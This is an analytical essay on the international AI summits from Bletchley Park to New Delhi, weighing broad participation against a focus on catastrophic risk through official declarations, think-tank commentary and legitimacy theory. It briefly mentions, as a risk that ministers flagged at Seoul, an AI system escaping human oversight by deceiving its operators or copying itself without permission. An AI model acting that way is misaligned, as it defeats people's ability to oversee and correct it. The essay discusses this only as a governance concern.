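# Broad participation and the focus on catastrophic risk at the international AI summits

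## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, technology companies and researchers discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The first took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and Geneva will host the next in June 2027. The summits are not part of the United Nations, and the declarations governments sign at them are not legally binding.

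Britain started the series out of concern about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In November 2023 the standard example was GPT-4, the OpenAI model that powered the paid version of ChatGPT. GPT-4 could write code, summarise a contract or tutor a student in chemistry. A bank's fraud detector is not frontier AI because it does only one job. GPT-4 no longer qualifies either, because the technology has improved. Some writers use "advanced AI" to mean much the same thing.

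Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large, possibly irreversible harm from AI. For example, a model might give a terrorist group competent step-by-step help in making a biological weapon that the group could not have found elsewhere. Ministers at the Seoul summit included that danger in their joint statement, along with the danger that a system might escape human oversight by deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission. A recruitment tool that unfairly rejects women also does real harm, but people can find the fault and switch the tool off. Most writers separate catastrophic risks from other risks roughly on this basis.

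Broad participation can mean three things. A summit can include more states. It can admit more kinds of non-state participants, especially civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, unions and charities). It can also cover more subjects, such as jobs, energy use and access to computing power. A host can do any of these without the others, and the four summits combined them differently.

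### The four meetings

The British government held the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 and deliberately kept it small. In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), it promised to gather "a small number" of countries, academics, civil society representatives and companies that had already thought about the subject. Matt Clifford, an investor who led much of the planning, expected about 100 people, citing the size of the venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, which sent a delegation, afterwards counted 140 people.

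The higher figure is easier to believe because the guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) already has 120 names: 27 foreign governments, 7 multilateral bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, and 46 universities, research institutes and civil society organisations. The list included the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for AI Safety, which campaign on catastrophic risk, as well as the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are better known for work on bias and on how AI affects ordinary people. Bletchley therefore had a fairly broad mix of participants for its size, though its subject was narrow.

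Participation was even narrower on the second day, when the leaders' session on testing brought together ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), does not list China or any civil society group.

China had, however, signed the summit's main document the day before. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is best known for its warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also called bias, privacy and the protection of human rights critically important, and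 noted the importance of bridging the digital divide. But the two lines of work they agreed on dealt only with frontier AI. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies in each country to address them. They also resolved to broaden their cooperation "with further countries", so they planned some widening from the beginning.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was a smaller event than Bletchley, and the Korean ministry had announced it as a "mini virtual summit". Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the hosts' three priorities as safety, innovation and inclusivity, by which they meant a fair sharing of AI's benefits. The agenda had therefore begun to grow in the six months since Bletchley. But according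 to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the invitation list was the same one Britain had used for Bletchley, and China was again invited only to the ministers' meeting.

At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration and a short annex on safety science. The same ten countries had been in the closed session at Bletchley. Australia joined the outcome document but not the video session, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A day later, 27 countries and the European Union signed a Ministerial Statement. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories since Bletchley, and Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign again, although Asia Business Daily, a Korean newspaper, listed China among the delegations at the ministers' session. The newspaper's article *Promoting Low-Power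 AI Semiconductors … 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted* put the attendance at 21 delegations plus 22 people from companies, universities and civil society. Since there were more signatories than delegations, either some governments signed without attending, as Australia had the day before, or the newspaper's count is too low.

The ministers at Seoul wrote about catastrophic risk in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley, though they preferred the word "severe". In their statement, available in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) from Australia's Department of Industry, they committed to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe unless reduced. The leaders' declaration also notes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made at the summit.

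France held a larger summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. *France's AI Action Summit*, from CSIS, puts attendance at more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state. On the opening day, China Daily (2025) reported the organisers' figures of nearly 100 countries and more than 1,000 people from business and civil society alone, which would make the total larger once government delegates are added. Artists and journalists joined officials, companies and researchers at an open forum on the first day, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit*. Heads of state and government held their plenary on the second day, and more than 100 side events took place around the summit.

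Participation in the preparation was also wider. Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry chaired a working group on AI governance that met for seven months. According to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, it included 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations. It was one of several working groups, whose influence on the result varied.

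The Paris declaration, the third in the summit series, concerns inclusive and sustainable AI "for people and the planet". The signatories set six priorities: access to AI, openness and trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, jobs, environmental sustainability, and international coordination. In a short paragraph on safety near the end, they praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and committed to keep addressing one named risk, the risk to the integrity of information. CSIS counted 61 signatories. The English text from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and the French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), list the same 60: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China signed. The United States did not, and neither did the United Kingdom, which had founded the series.

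India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in the week of 16 February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) noted that it was the first of the summits in the Global South. Chatham House's commentary *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the summit, reported that Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people at the conference and the exhibition beside it. The programme had seven themes, which the Indian government called chakras: human capital, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth.

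Members of the public could attend the New Delhi summit, and the organisers accredited civil society sessions as part of the main programme. But civil society could not enter on the day that Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives, according to *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), an article for the Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in the technology industry.

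The New Delhi Declaration had the support of 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 92: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The supporters include the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran. The declaration's section on "secure and trusted AI" commends voluntary measures by industry and a shared collection of technical tools. The words "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the declaration.

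The attendance figures for the four summits cover different groups. Britain's 100 were invited delegates at closed discussions, and the people in the ministers' room in Seoul were in much the same position. India's quarter of a million includes everyone officials expected to visit a public exhibition, most of whom had no contact with the leaders and no part in drafting the declaration. The signatory counts are a better guide to how many states took part, although a signatory may only have sent its agreement later.

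| Summit | Date and host | Attendance | Who could come | Signatories | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | 1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park; United Kingdom | About 100 planned; 140 by South Korea's count | Invited governments, companies, academics and civil society | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Bletchley Declaration |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024, online and in Seoul; South Korea with the United Kingdom | Ministers' session: 21 delegations and 22 others | Largely the Bletchley list | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement |
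| AI Action Summit | 10–11 February 2025, Paris; France, with India as co-chair | More than 1,000, from about 100 countries | Wide invitation to the forum; leaders' plenary; side events | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| AI Impact Summit | Week of 16 February 2026, New Delhi; India | 250,000 expected, including the exhibition | Open to the public, except the leaders' day | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | New Delhi Declaration |

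### Who decides the guests and the agenda

These differences are largely due to the hosts. The series has no treaty, charter, permanent secretariat or membership rules, so the host government decides whom to invite and what to discuss. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative shortly before the Paris meeting, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) called the result an "improvised sequence of summits". They credited the regular meetings with keeping up pressure on companies and governments without any formal machinery, and noted that each summit had built on the one before. But they worried that too much depended on the host's ability to organise a complicated event quickly and secure promises from participants. Britain and South Korea knew the field of AI safety well, and later hosts might not know it as well.

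Each host was free to shape its summit. The name went from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". Britain admitted China to one part of the Bletchley summit but not the other, and South Korea kept that arrangement. France could invite a hundred countries and India could open its summit to the public without anyone's permission. The later discussion of why catastrophic risk lost its place on the agenda covers each government's reasons and world events at the time.

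The summits have some continuity because a past or future host has often helped run them, and governments usually name the next host at or around the current meeting. Britain co-chaired in Seoul, and India co-chaired in Paris a year before hosting its own summit. But no government is obliged to continue the series. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits and putting their effort into the UN and other existing bodies instead.

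Hickok and colleagues complain that the summits have no open process for choosing hosts or for setting an agenda several years ahead, so civil society groups, which lack a government's resources, can only react, often at the last minute, and find it hard to raise money or plan their travel. Hickok and colleagues also note that nobody formally checks whether the promises made at one summit have been kept by the next.

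Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the 2027 summit and that the United Arab Emirates would take over in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). In April 2026 Hickok and colleagues still described the Emirati plan as announced but unconfirmed, though the summit series has no body that could confirm it.

Some safety advocates argue that as the summits took in more states, more kinds of participant and more subjects, they stopped doing what no other forum did, which was to get governments and the leading companies to work on catastrophic risk. Advocates of inclusion argue that a small meeting of officials, companies and chosen experts has no accepted right to set norms for everyone else and favours the companies that already lead the field.

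## The argument that broad participation weakened work on catastrophic risk

Most people who make this argument regard Bletchley and Seoul as successes, and they attribute much of that success to small meetings with one main subject. They argue that the summits were most useful when they dealt with the most capable systems, because other bodies already dealt with AI's wider effects. In their view, only a few countries and companies can build such systems, so only those few need to agree, and they will not talk openly about dangerous capabilities in front of everyone else. They also argue that each subject added to the agenda takes time and attention from the rest, and that AI moves too fast to wait for a hundred governments to reach a meaningful agreement.

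Different writers supply different steps of the argument, and a reader can accept some and reject others. Several of the writers have a stake in the answer. Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on Bletchley, is a main co-author of the 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues. Two of the other authors work at Google DeepMind, though according to the memo, not every author backs every recommendation.

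### What other forums already covered

Before the first summit, the UK government, which hosted it, accepted that AI could spread misinformation, entrench bias and automate jobs on a large scale, but considered existing international processes and national policy the best places to deal with those problems. The summit was meant to complement the work of bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and the Council of Europe.

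Lucia Velasco, an economist who spent a decade in the Spanish government, developed the idea into a theory of what the series was for in *The AI Summit Series*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that gives her own views. She points out that senior people already have the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum, a UNESCO summit on AI ethics and the UN telecoms agency's AI for Good summit to attend, and cannot go to everything. If the AI summits cover the same ground, she argues, presidents and chief executives will send deputies or stay away. The series could offer them a main focus on advanced AI, which no other major forum had.

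China's position strengthens this step of the argument. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, another GovAI post from the month before the Paris summit, Claire Dennis, Ben Clifford and colleagues argue that China does not accept the G7 or the OECD as legitimate places to settle global rules, but regards itself as a founding member of the summit series. China is also comfortable working through the UN, but Dennis and colleagues think the UN is badly suited to working out detailed technical agreements between major powers. They saw the summits as the only place where the United States, China and the leading companies could do that.

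That was a fair description in January 2025, but it is less accurate now. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that G7 leaders had a working lunch with AI executives in June 2026, and that all 193 UN member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the Dialogue's four themes. A broad AI summit therefore duplicates more of the work of other meetings than it did at the time of the Paris summit. But the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so a summit that handed over its wider subjects would leave them with a body that may not last.

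Critics of the "niche" idea object that it assumes people agree on which risks matter. Participants disagreed even at Bletchley, where the UK government's chair's statement records a range of views on priorities. Some suggested that AI's effects on democracy, human rights and equality might be just as urgent. Defenders can reply that frontier risk could be the less important problem and still need its own forum if nobody else is working on it.

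Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, wrote *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* in a personal capacity, and the British defence think tank RUSI published it. He says it "would be a mistake" to put extreme risk, inclusion, present-day harms and faster AI development back into one summit. He expects that this would set the communities working on each issue against one another and weaken the results on all of them.

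This reply answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Someone who works on biased hiring software might accept the division of labour in principle and still object if the forum that handles their problem is attended by junior officials rather than heads of government and chief executives.

### How few can build frontier AI

Before the Bletchley summit, Matt Clifford explained in *What does the future of AI look like?*, on a British government site, that start-ups were missing because only a small number of companies were building frontier AI. Tech Monitor quotes him denying that the summit would let the technology giants "pull up the drawbridge" behind them. He argued that companies with potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny and that those doing narrower work should be free to innovate.

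The same reasoning applies to states. *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer the week before the New Delhi summit, argues that only the United States and China can develop frontier models, that a couple of other countries matter to the supply chain, and that the rest of the world has to accept what Washington and Beijing decide. Figures in the UN Scientific Panel's first report are consistent with this view. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries.

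It is still unclear how many countries count as "few". Transformer means two, while Bletchley's closed session had ten and the European Union. Velasco and colleagues suggest a core group of 16, including Australia, Italy, Spain and the United Arab Emirates, and concede that deciding which countries are leading AI nations is not straightforward. They would consider a country's experts and regulations as well as its ability to develop advanced systems. That seems sensible, but it means that even the best-known proposal for a small group includes countries that cannot build a frontier model. The computing figures also don't show that the United States and China would strike a deal if left alone, which is a question for bargaining theory.

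A summit on a narrow subject can still have a broad guest list, and Bletchley is good evidence of this. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* notes that the British government defined the subject precisely and still invited countries from every region and income group. Chile, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the Philippines all signed a declaration about frontier AI. Velasco and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as an agreement that succeeded partly because its scope was so clear. Every UN member state has since joined it. The small number of frontier AI builders therefore explains whose agreement is essential, but it doesn't justify excluding other countries. Those who favor excluding them give secrecy as a further reason.

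### What governments will discuss in a crowded room

Speaking to Transformer, Velasco asked why an AI superpower would discuss any national security aspect of the technology with a country at the opposite end of AI development. She gave the example of a newly deployed model that had shown signs of "rogue behavior" at a particular facility. She argued that such talks need a smaller forum because nobody would want to go through the details with a hundred delegations.

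In his RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh applies the same reasoning outside the summits. He proposes that the British and American government institutes that test AI models work together on models before release, and then bring in allied countries with strong AI sectors. He suggests that a state on good terms with both China and the West, perhaps Singapore, could help the two sides reach a common understanding of the risks. He also thinks a narrow security agenda has a better chance of support in Washington because it does not call for heavy regulation across society.

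Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration gives some support to the worry about sensitive subjects. CSIS reported that a government spokesperson explained the refusal partly by the declaration's failure to "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". That criticism of the text does not prove that broad participation was to blame.

The Bletchley summit is a useful test of whether broad participation weakens work on catastrophic risk. The whole summit was about frontier AI, but its session on testing models, the most sensitive part, was much smaller than the opening day. This suggests that a summit can invite many participants as long as it keeps one session small, which is a weaker conclusion than Transformer's case against New Delhi requires.

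The small session also had a drawback, because it left out China, whose involvement Dennis and colleagues treat as essential. Velasco's question about incentives applies just as well to the United States and China, which have more to hide from each other than either has from Rwanda. It is hard to know from outside whether the ten governments in the session spoke more frankly than they would have in front of thirty. This step in the argument rests mostly on plausible reasoning about incentives and very little on observation.

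### Leaders' time and negotiators' drafts

The agenda grew from one subject at Bletchley to seven at New Delhi. Paris, in between, had five workstreams, with safety as part of the one on trust. Before Paris, Velasco warned that government and company leaders cannot go deeply into several workstreams at one meeting, so they either spread their attention thinly or neglect some subjects. She also worried that a host government with a modest budget would struggle to build on its predecessors' work if that work covered a dozen topics, and that promises would pile up from summit to summit until they became hard to track.

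Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which organises international discussions on AI governance, had the same concern about India's seven themes. He told Transformer that the wider agenda risked "a dilution" of what Bletchley had started, and that a good consultant would advise the hosts to push one thing or perhaps two. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, disagreed that the summit lacked focus. He called the agenda "wide and comprehensive" and said that the safety of frontier models was still under discussion. A working group led by Brazil and Japan was preparing a shared collection of testing tools and a governance framework. But Singh thought the conversation had moved on since Bletchley and that "the worst has not come true" in the previous two years.

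Transformer was unpersuaded, noting that only a week earlier Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models. It argued that the New Delhi summit was trying to please everyone and that the summit series had diluted the core work that had been its strength. It still expected New Delhi to be slightly better than Paris, where the French hosts had largely ignored the risks.

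Paris is the clearest case of a summit sidelining safety work. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary, researchers and companies presented their work on security threats at hastily organised sessions in hotels around the city, and the International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. Governments had commissioned that report, a survey of the evidence on AI risk by about a hundred experts, at Bletchley. Many companies had written the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, but none presented one at the event. CSIS observed that they used the stage to show new products.

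It is less clear that the other subjects pushed safety out, because some people who care about those subjects were also dissatisfied. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, complained to Euronews that the declaration did not deal adequately with real-world harms or with unequal access to computing power (Davies, 2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*). Ó hÉigeartaigh also found talk of present-day harms "notably muted". The summit favoured investment instead. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* blamed national self-interest and President Macron's wish to show off the French technology industry. A host with those aims could have sidelined safety just as easily at a meeting of thirty governments, so competition from other subjects explains only part of what happened in Paris.

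The drafting problem has more to do with the number of governments. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, told Davies that when so many countries draft a text together, they look for the smallest common denominator and often end up with platitudes. CSIS likewise judged that the much larger attendance in Paris made consensus harder to reach. Adding subjects makes this worse because it brings in more parties. Velasco and colleagues give the example of misinformation. Once a summit takes it up as a general problem, many more technology companies have an interest in the result, and negotiators have to deal with existing disputes over social media.

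### The pace of AI and the pace of agreement

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Tanner and colleagues report the UN panel's findings that agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate, this capacity would have grown about two- to threefold in the six months between the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and will grow five- to sixteenfold in the sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, told GZERO Media (2026) that AI was evolving faster than the institutions responsible for overseeing it.

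International bodies open to all countries are slow compared with those rates. UN members committed in 2024 to a global dialogue on AI, which first met in July 2026. Dennis and colleagues estimated that the summit series' focus may have saved years compared with the usual way of building an international institution.

The growing gaps between summits are weaker evidence for the dilution argument than they seem, because some of its proponents recommended longer gaps. Velasco and colleagues warned that meeting every six months strained the organisers and favoured one summit a year with a smaller technical meeting in between. Dennis and colleagues thought six to nine months might be about right. The Swiss government plans a series of events in the months before the Geneva summit, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications.

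Broad summits have also managed to agree on time. Sixty signatories backed the Paris text and about ninety backed the New Delhi Declaration, in each case within days of the meeting. But *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that the New Delhi Declaration took much of its language from earlier UN resolutions. At the same summit, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that early forms of superintelligence could be a couple of years away. This step of the argument therefore needs a small revision. A wide group can agree quickly on positions its members have already accepted elsewhere, but by definition they have no such positions on a new danger.

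Speed can also be a reason to keep a broad summit going. One governance expert told Transformer that the series' survival mattered most, so that governments would have somewhere to meet if something went badly wrong around 2029. A summit that has lost its focus can still serve that purpose if the leading countries keep attending.

### More subjects or more participants

The best-known critics of the Paris summit hardly mentioned how many people were invited. Bengio wrote on X that AI posed major risks on a timescale that required world leaders to take them much more seriously, and that the summit "missed this opportunity", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). In Transformer, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the draft declaration's omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Max Tegmark,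 the MIT physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Davies that the text consisted of "appeasing words that lack substance", and said this weakness had led countries not to sign. Tegmark's explanation fits Britain's refusal but not that of the United States, which reportedly disliked the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, argued in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the declaration wasted space on the energy use of chatbots and on general phrases about inclusion. He was glad that Britain and the United States did not sign it. But he did not want to leave decisions to experts alone, and wrote that companies could not shape such a technology without input from citizens.

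Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement for the company. He asked for the next summit to prioritize a lead for democracies in AI, the technology's security risks, and its effects on jobs and the economy. This agenda is broader than the return to safety alone that he is sometimes quoted as wanting, and it overlaps with the Paris agenda, which had work as one of its five themes. His call for a democratic lead would also be awkward at a small meeting of the AI powers, which would need China to take part.

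Those who worry about participants worry mainly about the number of states. In a post for GovAI, Velasco objects to added topics but asks for companies and civil society to have a larger part, including equal representation on planning committees, while governments keep the final decision. She wants fewer countries only for sensitive talks and for settling an agreement, and she and her colleagues propose a two-track model for that purpose. They renewed the proposal in their July 2026 update so that wider public engagement would not come at the expense of work on frontier AI.

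Some people in AI safety think the field had too few participants to begin with. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, told Transformer that AI safety had done a poor job of bringing in the Global South, which she called a flaw. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, agreed. At the New Delhi summit, she launched a research network on AI safety with partners including the Digital Futures Lab and ITS Rio. Russell, who had condemned the Paris text a year earlier, told Fortune (2026) that he came to New Delhi because "it really helps if each of the governments understand this issue."

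## The argument that narrow summits lack legitimacy and favour leading companies

Critics objected to the narrow format before the first summit began. On 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published a letter to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, calling the event "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, a federation of 48 British unions, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Signatories included the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International, Privacy International and Mozilla (Cantwell-Corn, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, 2023).

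The letter, published in full by the TUC, describes the summit as a "closed door event" too focused on speculative dangers from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The signatories wanted the communities most exposed to AI's harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

Some of the people who attended the summit were also unhappy with how few had been invited. On the first day, seven attending organisations, including the American Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), and five individual experts at the summit signed the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They called their views "the perspectives of a limited few" because the government had invited so small a part of civil society. Another signatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is a British think tank that works on extreme risks, so the complaint did not come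 only from people who doubt those risks.

Both groups of signatories argued that dealing with present harms would prepare governments for future ones. A regulator that can demand independent tests and penalise a company over a biased hiring system already has some of the powers it would need over a dangerous frontier model. The argument is plausible for testing, liability and enforcement, but less so for biological weapons, where officials need specialist knowledge they would not gain from employment or data protection cases.

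### Two ways to earn acceptance

These complaints rely heavily on the idea of legitimacy. Political scientists often start from a distinction that Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, took from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Under input legitimacy, or government by the people, citizens should accept a decision because it expresses their own preferences. Under output legitimacy, or government for the people, they should accept it because it solves a problem they could not solve alone.

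On the input side, a meeting of about 100 invited guests has a reasonable defence, since governments were among the guests. A British minister told the UK Parliament that the 28 countries behind the Bletchley Declaration represented a majority of the world's population and economy. That defence doesn't cover the second day's closed session on testing, because the ten countries and the European Union that took part had a combined population of about 1.1 billion, roughly one in seven people in the world.

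Scharpf's account of output legitimacy considerably supports the case for small meetings. He argues that consensus provides excellent input legitimacy, because people cannot complain that something they agreed to wronged them, but that seeking it among parties with conflicting interests may prevent any effective solution. In his view, output legitimacy also requires safeguards, such as courts, open debate and officials who answer to voters, to keep public power working for the common interest and away from special interests. This condition is awkward for summits with many companies present, because the summits have no such safeguards of their own and depend on those of the governments that attend.

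Scharpf was writing about states, which can force people to obey. Nobody has to obey a summit declaration, so a summit presumably needs less legitimacy than a parliament. Supporters of a small core group agree that it still needs some to set expectations for people who were not there. Velasco and colleagues, who proposed the two-track model, define a summit's legitimacy as its "broadly recognized fairness, representativeness, and authority" as a place for decisions on advanced AI.

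### A standard for global bodies

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane offer a more exact test in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), which distinguishes between a body that people believe has the right to rule and one that really has it. They reject a worldwide vote as the source of that right because no global political community exists to hold one. They also think the consent of states is insufficient, since many governments are undemocratic and poor democracies often have little choice but to join.

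They propose a standard with three parts:

- Democratic states that respect rights should give the body their continuing consent.
- The body should avoid serious injustice, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would, and behave roughly as it claims to. The better it does on these counts, the stronger its claim.
- It should give outsiders the information they need to judge it, and allow them to challenge its goals and the terms on which it answers for its conduct.

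The third part matters most when outsiders cannot see how a body works. Buchanan and Keohane compare these outsiders to a used-car buyer, who may reasonably assume the worst if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car.

The standard is meant for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which issues rules and penalises violations, and the summits are not bodies of that kind. Applied loosely, though, it gives Bletchley a mixed result. Many democracies consented, including India, Brazil and Kenya. The summit arguably offered a benefit that no other forum did, which is the main argument of those who want a narrow agenda. Its claim to integrity is weaker, because the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes a "broad and inclusive discussion" and the civil society guests disagreed.

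Bletchley does worst on the third part of Buchanan and Keohane's standard. The leaders met the companies behind closed doors, and the series has no secretariat or formal process that would let outsiders check what followed. New Delhi had far more participants but did little better. By this standard, regular public reporting might do more for a summit's legitimacy than inviting more participants. Buchanan and Keohane say explicitly that, for now, a global body can be legitimate without the participation of everyone it affects.

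Buchanan and Keohane also accept that openness can do damage. Negotiators who bargain in public tend to take aggressive positions, which makes talks more likely to fail. That supports Velasco's case for small meetings. But Buchanan and Keohane still want a strong presumption of openness, which anyone who wants closed talks has to overcome.

### A say for those who bear the effects

Advocates of inclusion usually argue first from fairness. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN Secretary-General's expert advisory body on AI, examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations. Seven countries were parties to all of them and 118 were parties to none. Most of the 118 were in the Global South, loosely the poorer and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

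The count somewhat exaggerates the exclusion, because the advisory body deliberately left out a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions. It is also out of date. By that count, 118 of the UN's 193 members belonged to none of the initiatives and 75 belonged to at least one. Now 90 countries support the New Delhi Declaration, so at least 15 or so of the 118 must have joined a summit text since.

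Signing is a modest form of participation, however. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) argues that countries of the Global Majority (roughly the Global South) should help originate agreements, and that inviting them to the sidelines or asking them to sign a finished text is not enough. By that standard, the New Delhi declaration's long list of supporters is little evidence of broad participation unless we know who drafted it.

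Scharpf explains why outsiders might have a claim. In the 1990s, the German central bank's interest rates affected employment in France, where nobody had voted for the people who set them. Many countries are in a similar position with AI. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said in New Delhi that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies", according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). On that view, even most rich countries are affected by decisions made elsewhere.

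Transformer's answer, that countries which cannot build frontier models have little bargaining power, may be right, but it doesn't address the moral claim. That claim gets stronger the more seriously one takes catastrophic risk. A biased loan system in Ohio mostly harms people in Ohio, but an engineered pandemic or an AI system that had escaped human control could harm people in Peru whether or not Peru attended the summit.

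What the claim entitles people to is less clear. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international law and institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are not democratic. If a small group prevented a disaster, the countries it left out would have benefited too. Those countries could still ask how they were supposed to know beforehand that the group would act for them.

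### Which harms count as safety

The signatories of the October 2023 letter gave examples of harms that the Bletchley summit had pushed aside: workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers unfairly profiled by postcode, and people subjected to biometric surveillance or discredited predictive policing. They considered these safety problems and believed a summit with different guests would have treated them that way.

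Campaigners also pointed out that the host government had its own interests. ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation, noted that the policing minister was pressing police leaders in England and Wales to double their use of retrospective facial recognition. It suggested that this helped explain the government's careful choice of guests. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group made a similar complaint about British public bodies that were already using automated decision-making. On this view, focusing on hypothetical future systems lets a government avoid scrutiny of the systems it already uses.

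The suspicion that narrow summits favour leading companies is reasonable, but Britain's guest list is weak evidence for it. Although Britain invited critics of present-day AI, it had chosen frontier AI as the subject before they arrived, so control of the agenda seems to have mattered more than who attended.

Later events also support this argument. In their 2026 review of all four summits, Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but keep it out of setting the agenda and making decisions. In New Delhi, they write, the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". They welcomed the declaration's attention to access and local innovation but thought it fell short on human rights.

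According to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), the New Delhi summit recorded 600,000 participants and was the first that people could attend without an invitation. But it coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Its only all-women panel was held in a distant room in the last session of the last day. On that panel, the former White House science official Alondra Nelson criticised the exclusion of civil society from the main discussions. Nelson and Okolo had both signed the communiqué at Bletchley, and their complaint about New Delhi, a summit several thousand times larger, was much the same.

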